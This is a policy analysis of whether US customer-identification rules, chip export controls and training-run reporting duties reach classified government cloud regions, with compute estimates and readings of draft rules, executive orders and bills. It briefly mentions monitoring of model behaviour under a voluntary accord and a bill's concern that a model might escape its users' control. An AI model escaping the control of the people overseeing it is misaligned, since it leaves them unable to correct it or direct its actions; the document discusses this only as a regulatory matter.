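Amazon said in November 2025 that it would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. What that capacity could support can be estimated from NVIDIA's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed is about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. (NVIDIA also advertises double that for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero.) Running at 40 per cent of the first figure for 90 days, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

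A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need about 32,500 chips. NVIDIA rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling would raise that to about 1.4 kilowatts, so the cluster would draw about 45 megawatts.

| Size of a 90-day run | H100 chips | Power for the H100s | Share of 1.3 gigawatts | Blackwell Ultra chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 45 megawatts | 3.5% | 14,300 |
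| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 455 megawatts | 35% | 143,000 |

The last column is for a newer NVIDIA chip, Blackwell Ultra, which performs about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP a second at the same precision. It also performs more operations per unit of electricity, so the H100 power figures are somewhat high for anything Amazon would install now.

Amazon has not said how it will divide the 1.3 gigawatts, and GovCloud, which is unclassified, could take most of it. The smaller run would fit even if a single classified region got only a tenth of the capacity, since it would need about a third of those 130 megawatts. A run of 10^27 FLOP would fit only if one classified region got over a third of the total capacity and little else ran there.

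In August 2026 Amazon and NVIDIA published a second plan, which provides 100,000 of NVIDIA's AI chips for government work that Amazon describes as "classified at Impact Level 6 (IL6) and above". Unlike the 1.3 gigawatts, these chips are all for classified use. They are part of a programme of 2 million chips that AWS intends to install in 2027 and 2028. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) lists the programme's chip types as Blackwell Ultra and two later generations, Rubin and Rubin Ultra.

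If the government's share were all Blackwell Ultra and worked as one cluster, it could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days and 10^27 in a little over four months. Assuming one cluster is generous, because chips in a training run exchange results constantly. Developers therefore normally keep them on one site with very fast connections, and Amazon has not said how many sites will share the 100,000 chips. If it spread them evenly over its two Secret and two Top Secret regions, each region would have 25,000, still enough for 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. An agency would have to set aside every AI chip in the region for that time, so competition from everyday uses, such as analysts' chatbots, may limit training more than the number of chips does.

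None of this capacity is known to exist yet. Amazon said it would break ground in 2026 but, as MeriTalk pointed out, gave no locations or detailed building schedule. The August plan has no site or completion date either, and by early December 2026 no one had publicly announced that any part of either plan had opened.

It is harder to judge whether a large training run would have fit in the regions before these plans, because a smaller cluster can do the same amount of computation by running for longer. About 8,000 H100s, drawing 11 megawatts, would reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. Developers rarely train for that long, since better chips and methods arrive in the meantime, and an agency would probably do better to buy a model. But 8,000 chips is a modest number for a large cloud company, and no published figure shows whether a classified region has that many.

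The government already owns one machine outside the cloud that is large enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has 44,544 AMD chips, each with about the same peak speed as an H100 at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent of that peak, the run would take 66 days. The laboratory uses El Capitan for classified simulations of nuclear weapons, which take priority, and has not reported a training run near that scale.

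## Whether customer-identification rules reach a classified region

No know-your-customer rule in force in the United States appears to cover a classified region on American soil. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal comes closest, but it would apply only to accounts with a foreign customer or a foreign owner, and few accounts in these regions have either. Commerce put two narrower rules into force in 2026, which concern chips that leave the country. The 2024 proposal would most clearly have covered a friendly foreign intelligence service that rents machines from an American company.

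### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Both the law and the order address threats from abroad. The order required Commerce to propose rules under which American IaaS providers would verify the identity of foreign persons who open or keep accounts. It also allowed Commerce to restrict accounts linked to a foreign person or country with a record of hacking from American servers.

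Commerce asked for suggestions in September 2021 and received 21 comments. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the duty to report foreign customers' training runs and extended the identity checks to foreign companies that resell American cloud services. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined these requirements in one draft rule.

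The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule. It is unclear whether the department has withdrawn the proposal or left it pending. Even if Commerce finalised it in December 2026, providers might not have to comply until late 2027, because the bureau expected to allow them up to a year.

Commerce could still go ahead with the draft's identity checks, because President Trump left his own Order 13984 in place when he revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. Order 14110 had called for the training reports, and Order 13984 does not mention AI, so Commerce would probably need a new instruction from the president to bring them back.

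### Whether a classified region counts as cloud infrastructure

The draft rule applies to any "U.S. IaaS provider", meaning any US person that offers infrastructure as a service. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all qualify, so they would need a written Customer Identification Program for their ordinary business whether or not the rule covered their classified regions.

The draft defines such a service broadly and expressly includes machines dedicated to one customer. The definition mentions the internet only in an example, so an air gap would not take a region outside the rule. DISA does not regard Level 6 services as "commercially available", but that would not help a provider either, because the draft requires only that someone offer the service to a "consumer", a word it leaves undefined.

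It is less certain whether the definition covers on-site equipment, because under the definition the consumer "typically" does not manage most of the underlying hardware. An agency that bought a rack of Google's air-gapped cloud and ran it with its own staff might fall outside the definition, while an agency that left the hardware to a contractor might not. A finished chatbot in the same region would fall outside it because users cannot install their own software.

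### Why a US agency falls outside the identity checks

The decisive clause is § 7.302(d), which requires a provider to first determine whether a potential customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the rest of the rules do not apply to the account. The provider cannot rely on the customer's word alone and must use reasonable diligence to find out who the customer really is.

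US persons are citizens, lawful permanent residents, entities organised under US law, and any person located in the United States. A person is an individual or an entity. The list of entities includes partnerships, corporations and any "other organization", but it does not mention governments.

That omission could matter, because American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a law does not include the government. In Return Mail v. United States Postal Service (2019), the Supreme Court relied on this presumption when it held that a federal agency was not a "person" who could ask the Patent Office to review a patent. A court might read "person" in a regulation the same way.

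For the identity checks, it makes no difference whether an intelligence agency counts as a person, because it is not a foreign person either way. If it is a person, it is a US person, since it is organised under US law and located in the United States. If it isn't a person, it cannot be a foreign one, because the draft defines a foreign person as a person that is not a US person. An agency that a president created without a statute, as President Truman did with the National Security Agency in 1952, might not count as "organized under the laws", but it would still meet the location test.

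Beneficial owners cause no difficulty either. The draft defines them as individuals who own or control at least 25 per cent of a customer or exercise "substantial control" over it. Nobody owns a government agency, and the official who runs it is a US citizen.

The provider must still complete the first step, establishing that its customer is American, but in a classified region the contract and accreditation papers already do that. The draft is inconsistent about how much more the provider must collect. In the explanatory part, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes a minimum set of details for all prospective customers, including payment sources and the network addresses they connect from, but the proposed regulation itself requires those details only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. If Commerce followed the regulation's wording, a provider would not have to collect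 them from a US agency such as the CIA.

### The duty to report training runs

Section 7.308 of the draft requires a provider to report a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that results, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious hacking. The report is due within 15 days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider cannot avoid the duty by ignoring the signs.

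The report would give the same identifying details about the customer as the identity check, along with the training run's estimated number of operations, expected start and end dates, and type of AI chip. The provider would also describe how the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) are protected from theft, and list any break-ins in the past four years in which someone gained access to model weights or source code.

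The draft contains no FLOP threshold. Commerce intended to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed. The bureau said these conditions might include an amount of computing.

The draft's definition of "malicious cyber-enabled activities" excludes anything "authorized by or in accordance with U.S. law", so a lawful operation by US Cyber Command doesn't count as malicious. But the reporting test depends on what a model *could* do, and a model that finds software flaws for Cyber Command could also find them for a criminal who stole it. The exclusion therefore doesn't remove such a model from the category. An American agency falls outside the reporting duty because it isn't a foreign person, however dangerous its model may be.

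### Four customers

The draft gives different results for the customers who might plausibly use a classified region.

| Customer | Identity check (§ 7.302) | Training-run report (§ 7.308) |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agency | No | No, unless it trains a model for a foreign partner, where the draft is unclear |
| Cleared US contractor with American owners | No | The same |
| Cleared contractor with a foreign owner | Yes, if a foreign individual living abroad owns 25 per cent or has substantial control | Unclear |
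| Allied government agency | Yes, unless Commerce exempts it | Yes |

The intelligence agency's only uncertain case is a joint project. Suppose the National Security Agency rents machines in a classified region and trains a model there for its British counterpart, GCHQ. The account belongs to a US customer, so § 7.302 excludes it from the rules. But the training is "for" a foreign person, which § 7.308 covers. In one of the draft's examples, an American company has to report when it trains a model for a foreign company in a third company's building. Commerce evidently cared about who would receive the model, but it did not say which section prevails when the two conflict.

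A cleared contractor with American owners is a simpler case. It is organised under US law, and if it is a large listed company, usually no individual owns a quarter of the shares. The people with substantial control are its senior managers, who must be US citizens with clearances before the company can do classified work. The draft lets providers choose how to verify a customer, so a provider could presumably rely on the government's approval of the contractor, which is much more thorough than checking names and addresses.

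When a contractor has foreign owners, whether the check applies depends on details that have little to do with security. A beneficial owner must be an individual, so a British public company that owns an American contractor outright is not one, and it may have no shareholder with 25 per cent. The provider would then have to ask only whether someone abroad, such as the parent's chief executive, exercises substantial control. The bureau did not define "substantial control" and asked for comments on its meaning. A French citizen in Paris who owns 30 per cent of a small contractor would trigger the check, but would not after moving to Virginia, because any person located in the United States counts as a US person.

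The government limits a foreign owner's influence before it allows such a company to do classified work. Under a proxy agreement, for example, government-approved US citizens cast the owner's votes. That might settle the question of control, but the French investor would still own 30 per cent, and ownership alone is enough under the draft. The provider would therefore have to record details about an investor whom the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had already examined.

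It is unclear whether the provider would also have to report this contractor's training runs. The contractor is an American company training a model for the Defense Department, so the transaction does not seem to be by, for or on behalf of a foreigner. But the reporting form asks for the name of the foreign customer "or foreign beneficial owner of the customer", which suggests that the bureau expected reports about some American companies with foreign owners.

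An allied agency has no comparable argument for escaping the rule. GCHQ is organised under British law and has its headquarters in Britain. The presumption about governments gives it little help, because the Supreme Court held in Pfizer v. Government of India (1978) that a foreign government was a "person" that could sue under American antitrust law. The draft also calls for an address for inquiries when the customer is an entity other than a business, so the bureau plainly expected some customers that were not companies. The agency could argue that a liaison office in Washington makes it a person located in the United States, but on that reading almost any foreign organisation could escape the rule by opening an American office.

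If GCHQ rented machines directly from an American provider, the provider would have to record who controls the agency, how it pays, the network addresses it uses, and the date and time of each access. A log of when and from where a foreign intelligence service worked is sensitive in itself, and the provider would keep it for at least two years after the account closed. If the agency trained a large enough model, Commerce would learn the size and dates of the run.

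The location of the data centre would not change this. The draft covers services that a US person owns anywhere in the world and services that anyone operates in the United States. Which company signs the contract matters more. In the 2021 comments, companies argued that Order 13984 did not extend to the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed. An Australian subsidiary that ran a Top Secret cloud for the Australian government on its own machines would therefore have no obligations to Commerce. If it instead resold capacity from an account with its American parent, it would count as a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to make the subsidiary check its customers' identities.

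Some commenters warned that the power to restrict foreign accounts would drive customers to providers based in other countries. An allied intelligence service may be especially sensitive to that risk, since it would give a record of its activities to a company that must answer to a foreign commerce ministry. Other commenters doubted that identity checks would work, because skilled hackers can get past them. That objection is weaker for a classified region, where an impostor would also need a clearance and a connection to a closed government network.

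### What Commerce could exempt

Under § 7.306, the Commerce secretary could exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of customer from the identity checks, but only after finding that it follows good security practice to prevent abuse. An accredited classified region should pass that test easily, given the controls accreditation already requires.

The commerce secretary would also have to consult the defence secretary, the attorney general, the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence. Two of them lead departments or agencies that are major customers of classified regions. They could not impose an exemption, but the consultation would give them a formal chance to ask for one, and it is hard to imagine Commerce insisting on a customer-identification file for GCHQ if both objected.

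An exemption would not cover the training reports, because § 7.306 expressly leaves § 7.308 and the penalties section in force. A provider that kept an ally's training run secret at the ally's request could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a contract as large as the one Australia announced in 2024, twice the value would in theory be A$4 billion. Wilful violations could also lead to fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

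Commerce could still protect an ally by setting the technical conditions so high that few models qualified. Because those conditions depend on the model and not the customer, a threshold that excused an allied agency's model would also excuse an equally capable model from a Chinese company.

### What the annual certification would disclose

The identity checks apply to each account, but § 7.304 would require each provider to send Commerce a certification about its whole business. In the first certification and each yearly update, the provider would state how many IaaS customers and employees it has, how it verifies foreign customers, and which tools it uses to detect hacking and large training runs. It would also list its foreign resellers and describe its services and customers in other countries.

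The draft has no separate provision for classified business. A single customer total would reveal almost nothing about a classified region, because its few customers would be counted with a large provider's many ordinary accounts. A description of monitoring tools is more sensitive, because if a provider uses the same software in its classified region as elsewhere, an accurate description could help an intruder in either place. The draft does not say whether the certification must cover tools used only in the classified region.

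A cautious provider could probably avoid the problem. After companies asked for flexibility, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed letting each one fit its programme to its services and risks. Amazon could state in one sentence that accounts in its Secret and Top Secret regions belong to verified US persons, and describe its monitoring only for the commercial cloud. Commerce could ask for a copy of the full programme within ten days, assess the company's compliance and request an audit. None of those powers clearly extends to inspecting a classified facility, and an auditor without a clearance could not enter one.

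The description of foreign business would be harder to keep general. If the American parent itself provided a Top Secret region to an ally, that region would be part of its customer base abroad. Australia has publicly announced its cloud, so mentioning it would reveal little. But mentioning an ally that had kept its arrangement secret would disclose the arrangement to Commerce staff who might not be cleared to know about it.

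Cost was the most common complaint in 2021. The bureau estimated that a company would need an average of 274 hours to set up its first programme, which is a small burden for the four providers of classified regions compared with accreditation.

### Chip exports to China

The rules that Commerce has put into force start with controls on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a final rule published on 15 January 2026, now lets the bureau consider licences to send AI chips below set performance limits to China case by case instead of refusing them automatically. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives NVIDIA's H200 as an example of such a chip.

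One of the limits uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). To calculate it, an engineer takes the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second and multiplies it by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the result is the same. If different lengths give different results, the highest result counts. Like FLOP/s, TPP measures hardware speed, not how long anyone uses the hardware.

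The January rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 that also stay under a limit on memory speed. The H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100, qualifies. Blackwell Ultra, which Amazon and NVIDIA plan to install for government customers, has a TPP of at least 36,000, so it does not qualify.

These licences come with a know-your-customer condition, presumably to keep the chips from users whom the bureau has not approved. The condition is tied to licences for China or Macau, which nobody needs to install chips in an American data centre. Another condition may matter more to classified regions. According to PolicyRisk, exporters must certify that the United States has enough supply and that the sale will not delay American orders, which would include the 100,000 chips in Amazon's government plan.

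### The 2026 remote-access rule

A Chinese company that cannot import the best chips can still rent them in another country. For years, the position of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed this. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to export rules. BIS confirmed that position in 2014.

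The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this opening. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round export controls through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and the bureau issued it.

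The interim final rule's main provision, § 744.24, still controls the supply of chips, not the rental of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Computing is significant above a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000.

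In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At most about 330 Blackwell Ultra chips are needed to reach the same total. The threshold is far lower than those used in training-run rules. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold also counts only computing used by the listed companies, so a data centre with 100,000 chips stays below it if those companies together use no more than 700 H100s.

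The rule includes a customer check. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the bureau as requiring data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including their direct and indirect owners. This is probably the closest any American rule in force comes to a know-your-customer duty for cloud companies. Johnson describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries, but Morrison Foerster and Wiley Rein both describe a control based on where the customer is headquartered, which fits the bureau's concern with third countries.

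A classified region in the United States is outside the rule for two separate reasons. First, when NVIDIA delivers chips to an Amazon data centre in Ohio, nothing leaves the country, so the delivery is not an export or re-export. It is also not an "in-country transfer", which in export law means a change of user or use within a foreign country. Second, even if the delivery did count, the region's customers are American agencies and cleared contractors, and a company with a Chinese parent could not realistically get the clearance it would need to become a customer. A region could therefore hold any number of chips without providing computing that counts towards the threshold.

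An allied classified region abroad is a closer case, because its chips are exported from the United States (to Australia, for instance) and § 744.24 applies worldwide. But the exporter needs a licence under that section only if it knows that the data centre will serve the listed companies above the threshold, and a Top Secret region for Australian intelligence agencies will not.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the Commerce secretary sees a high risk of diversion to other countries. It exempts qualifying deliveries to companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports them. If Singapore's defence ministry ordered a secret cloud from an American company, Commerce would therefore learn about the chips through a report or a licence application, but it would not learn what the ministry did with them.

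Morrison Foerster lists the threshold, and how computing is added up across sites, among the key issues companies should consider commenting on. Data centres count as one if they operate as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between them. The firm advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves listed companies from the rest. A provider that rents chips to Chinese companies from a commercial site in Europe would not have to add the machines in its air-gapped classified region to the total, because that region is already separate and cannot share work with the commercial site.

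The firm also calls some of the bureau's statements contestable, particularly those about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve the listed companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence.

The November rule also formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of some AI models' weights, but the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The control on weights used a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so it could have applied when an agency sent an ally a very large model trained in a classified region, although export law has exceptions for the government's own shipments. Without that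 control, the size of a training run no longer makes a model's weights subject to an export licence.

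## Whether duties to report large training runs reach government work

The identity checks depend on whether a foreigner holds or owns the account. Other rules and proposals require reports from whoever trains a large model or owns a large cluster of chips, so being American would not exempt a contractor. The United States had a policy of this kind from October 2023 to January 2025. Its wording covered companies even when they did classified work, but probably not the government agencies themselves. No binding federal duty has replaced it. Under the main bill now in Congress, the Commerce Department would learn more about the developers than about their training runs.

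### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required the commerce secretary to collect reports on models and on computing clusters. Companies had to report if they were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. They had to describe their current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected the weights, and to provide the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

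Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to clusters with a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre. In H100s, the cluster threshold is

10^20 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 101,000 chips,

or about 44,000 Blackwell Ultras. If Amazon split the 100,000 chips in its August 2026 plan evenly over four classified regions, each region would fall well short of that, although it could still complete a reportable training run. The El Capitan supercomputer would fall short too. These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. The order did not name a precision, and at 8 bits, where the chips run twice as fast, each of Amazon's regions would be just over the threshold.

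Reporting the location of a larger classified cluster would have been sensitive. Microsoft, for example, keeps the sites of its Top Secret regions private, but it would have had to tell Commerce the location of any cluster above the threshold.

President Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The act allows the government to demand information from "any person", which it defines to include companies, other organised groups, and state and local governments. The definition does not mention federal agencies. The duty to report training applied to "companies", so an agency that trained its own model did not have to report it. The duty to report computing clusters also covered "other organizations or entities", but Commerce could not demand more than the act allowed, so an agency probably did not have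 to report its own supercomputer either.

A company training a model for an agency could not avoid reporting in this way. Section 4.2 made no exception for classified work or for national security systems, the legal category for computers that agencies use for intelligence, military command and similar purposes. Elsewhere in the order, President Biden exempted national security systems from the guidance on how agencies should use AI, leaving them to the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* of October 2024, which applied mainly to agencies. Lawyers usually infer that drafters who include an exception in one section and omit it from another did so deliberately, but the drafters may not have considered classified regions.

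The order required Commerce to consult the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence on the technical conditions, which gave both a chance to raise the subject.

### The September 2024 proposal and the revocation

Commerce began collecting reports before it had a regulation. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from the leading developers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey that year. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent reporting system.

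A US person would have had to notify the bureau each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above 10^20 operations a second, that it had under way or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions to be answered within 30 days. It expected no more than 15 companies to meet these thresholds.

The proposal had no exception for contractors on classified programmes. A contractor would have had to disclose a secret training run up to six months before it began, and that advance notice would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The bureau acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. But it planned to receive the first notice by email, and a contractor cannot lawfully send classified information to an ordinary email address.

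President Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The bureau never issued a final rule. A future president could order the reports again without a new AI law if the Defense Production Act were still in force. Congress has to renew most of that act every few years. Commerce already uses the act's power to collect information to survey defence suppliers.

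### Voluntary arrangements since 2025

President Trump's order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409, is much less demanding. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a model with strong hacking abilities for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Whether a model qualifies depends on classified tests of its capabilities, not on the size of its training run. A developer may ask for a decision on this while the model is still under development, but does not have to report that training has started. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

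The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the tests cover too few models. But developers may not feel entirely free to decline. The same paper mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. As of mid-October 2026, the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

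The order's timing is a weakness for classified work because the 30-day period ends with a model's release, and an agency that commissions a model for its own use may never release it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company monitors a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent committee of the board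 receives reports from all of them. The government receives none of these reports under the terms Mascellino describes.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the accord. Of the four companies that run classified regions for US agencies, only Google signed. The other three, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, made no commitment under the accord about how their machines are used.

A signatory that trained a model under a classified contract would also find it hard to apply the last two layers, the outside auditor and the board committee. The auditor and the committee's directors would need clearances. Federal rules let a cleared company formally exclude most of its directors from classified information instead of having them cleared. A committee of excluded directors could learn that the company had a classified contract but nothing about the model.

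### The FRONTIER Act

Attempts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress in September 2026, when Republican senators blocked the fast-tracking of two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The main bill in the House is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and its five original cosponsors include the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One measure in Saxena's report would require transparency, incident reports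 and outside audits, which matches the FRONTIER Act. Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous 36 months.

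| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model before deploying it; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | The above, plus a published safety framework, yearly audit, registration, and risk reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

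An intelligence agency has no revenue in the ordinary sense, so it could fall only into the lowest tier. Its best argument for escaping that tier is that it gathers intelligence and does not operate in commerce. The bill does not expressly exclude federal agencies, but the Justice Department would enforce the duty by suing for civil penalties, and it would be strange for the attorney general to sue the CIA.

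A contractor would normally count as a developer, since the test applies to the company's business as a whole and not to the project. But the bill also requires that the model itself be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". Selling a model to an agency in another state looks like commerce. If the agency owned the model from the start and used it only for intelligence analysis, the contractor could argue that the model was never in commerce. In Circuit City Stores v. Adams (2001), the Supreme Court held that "in commerce" ordinarily covers less than "affecting commerce", which would support that argument.

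Even a developer that the bill clearly covers would not have to report a training run itself. Registration gives Commerce the company's name, addresses, principal owners and contact people. The model report describes the model's intended use, its restrictions and the results of risk assessments, but the bill does not require it to include the number of operations or the dates of training. The report is due when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Lending the model to that party mainly for development or testing does not count as deployment, so an agency could spend months trying out a finished model before its contractor had to file a report.

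The lowest tier matters most for specialised defence contractors. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s would cost about $140 million. A contractor could pay for such a run and stay far below the $1 billion threshold for registration and internal-use reports, so Commerce might not learn that the contractor was training frontier models until it delivered one.

The bill lets a developer postpone publishing its model report if it deploys the model under confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security". The developer must still send the report to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security by the day it deploys the model. A developer that cuts sensitive passages from a published report must also send that official the full text. The sponsors evidently expected Commerce to know about models kept secret from the public, but they did not say whether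 the reports could contain classified information or how a company would send them.

Another provision exempts only some of the risks from government work. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the National Security Agency used a model in an authorised cyberattack, the developer would not have to assess the damage as a catastrophic risk. It would still have to consider whether the model might escape its users' control, because such an escape would not be a lawful government activity.

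The proposal gives more attention to internal use than most earlier ones did. Every three months, a large developer would send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses itself, including unreleased ones. This requirement would cover a company that kept a model in a classified region and used it there to write software or generate training data. It is less clear whether the requirement would cover an agency's use of a contractor's model, since the agency is a third party.

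The commerce secretary could also suspend a developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Section 8, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a developer's work on that ground in any other way. Read literally, this could bar an authorising official from stopping a training run in a classified region on the ground that the model was slipping out of control, though the official could presumably cite ordinary security grounds instead. Commerce would have to notify Congress of each order within three days and could attach a classified annex. The notice would go to the commerce and judiciary committees, but not to the intelligence or armed services committees.

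### Two other bills

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same carve-out for lawful federal activity. Its definitions of developer and model do not mention commerce, so a contractor could not argue that a secret model falls outside the draft because it is not in commerce. But the draft counts a developer as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous year, which excludes an ordinary agency more clearly than the FRONTIER Act does.

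Some federal laboratories are harder to classify under both texts because private companies run them for the government. The company that manages Lawrence Livermore, which houses the El Capitan supercomputer, takes in well over $50 million a year. If it trained a large enough general-purpose model there, it could count as a frontier developer under the June draft, even though the government owned every machine.

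Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would send information to the intelligence community by requiring providers to give the National Security Agency's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. The bill defines frontier models by what they can do rather than by FLOP. An advisory board, whose members would need Top Secret clearances, would set up tests for dangerous abilities.

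Warner's bill is aimed at public releases, and the section's heading refers to testing "prior to public release". But the duty depends on introducing a model into commerce, which could include selling it to a single agency. The bill's register of models has the same ambiguity. It is meant to list models "available to the public", yet every provider must register a frontier model before introducing it into commerce. If a sale to one agency counts, a contractor would have to list a secret model in the register.

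### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, supplied much of the FRONTIER Act's language, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and the exclusion of lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires a company to tell the state that it has begun a training run.

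A state cannot apply a law requiring reports of large training runs to a federal agency. Since McCulloch v. Maryland (1819), the Supreme Court has held that states may not regulate the federal government's operations or single it out for worse treatment.

Contractors have less protection from state rules than federal agencies do. In North Dakota v. United States (1990), the court upheld a state rule that made distillers file monthly reports on liquor they sold to military bases. The rule was part of a general system for tracking alcohol, and it regulated the suppliers rather than the bases. A general duty on AI developers to report incidents could be upheld on the same reasoning. In Leslie Miller v. Arkansas (1956), however, the court held that Arkansas could not require a builder on an air force base to obtain a state licence, because the federal government had already decided that the builder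 was fit for the job. That decision would be an obstacle for a state that tried to make a contractor register before training a model for an agency.

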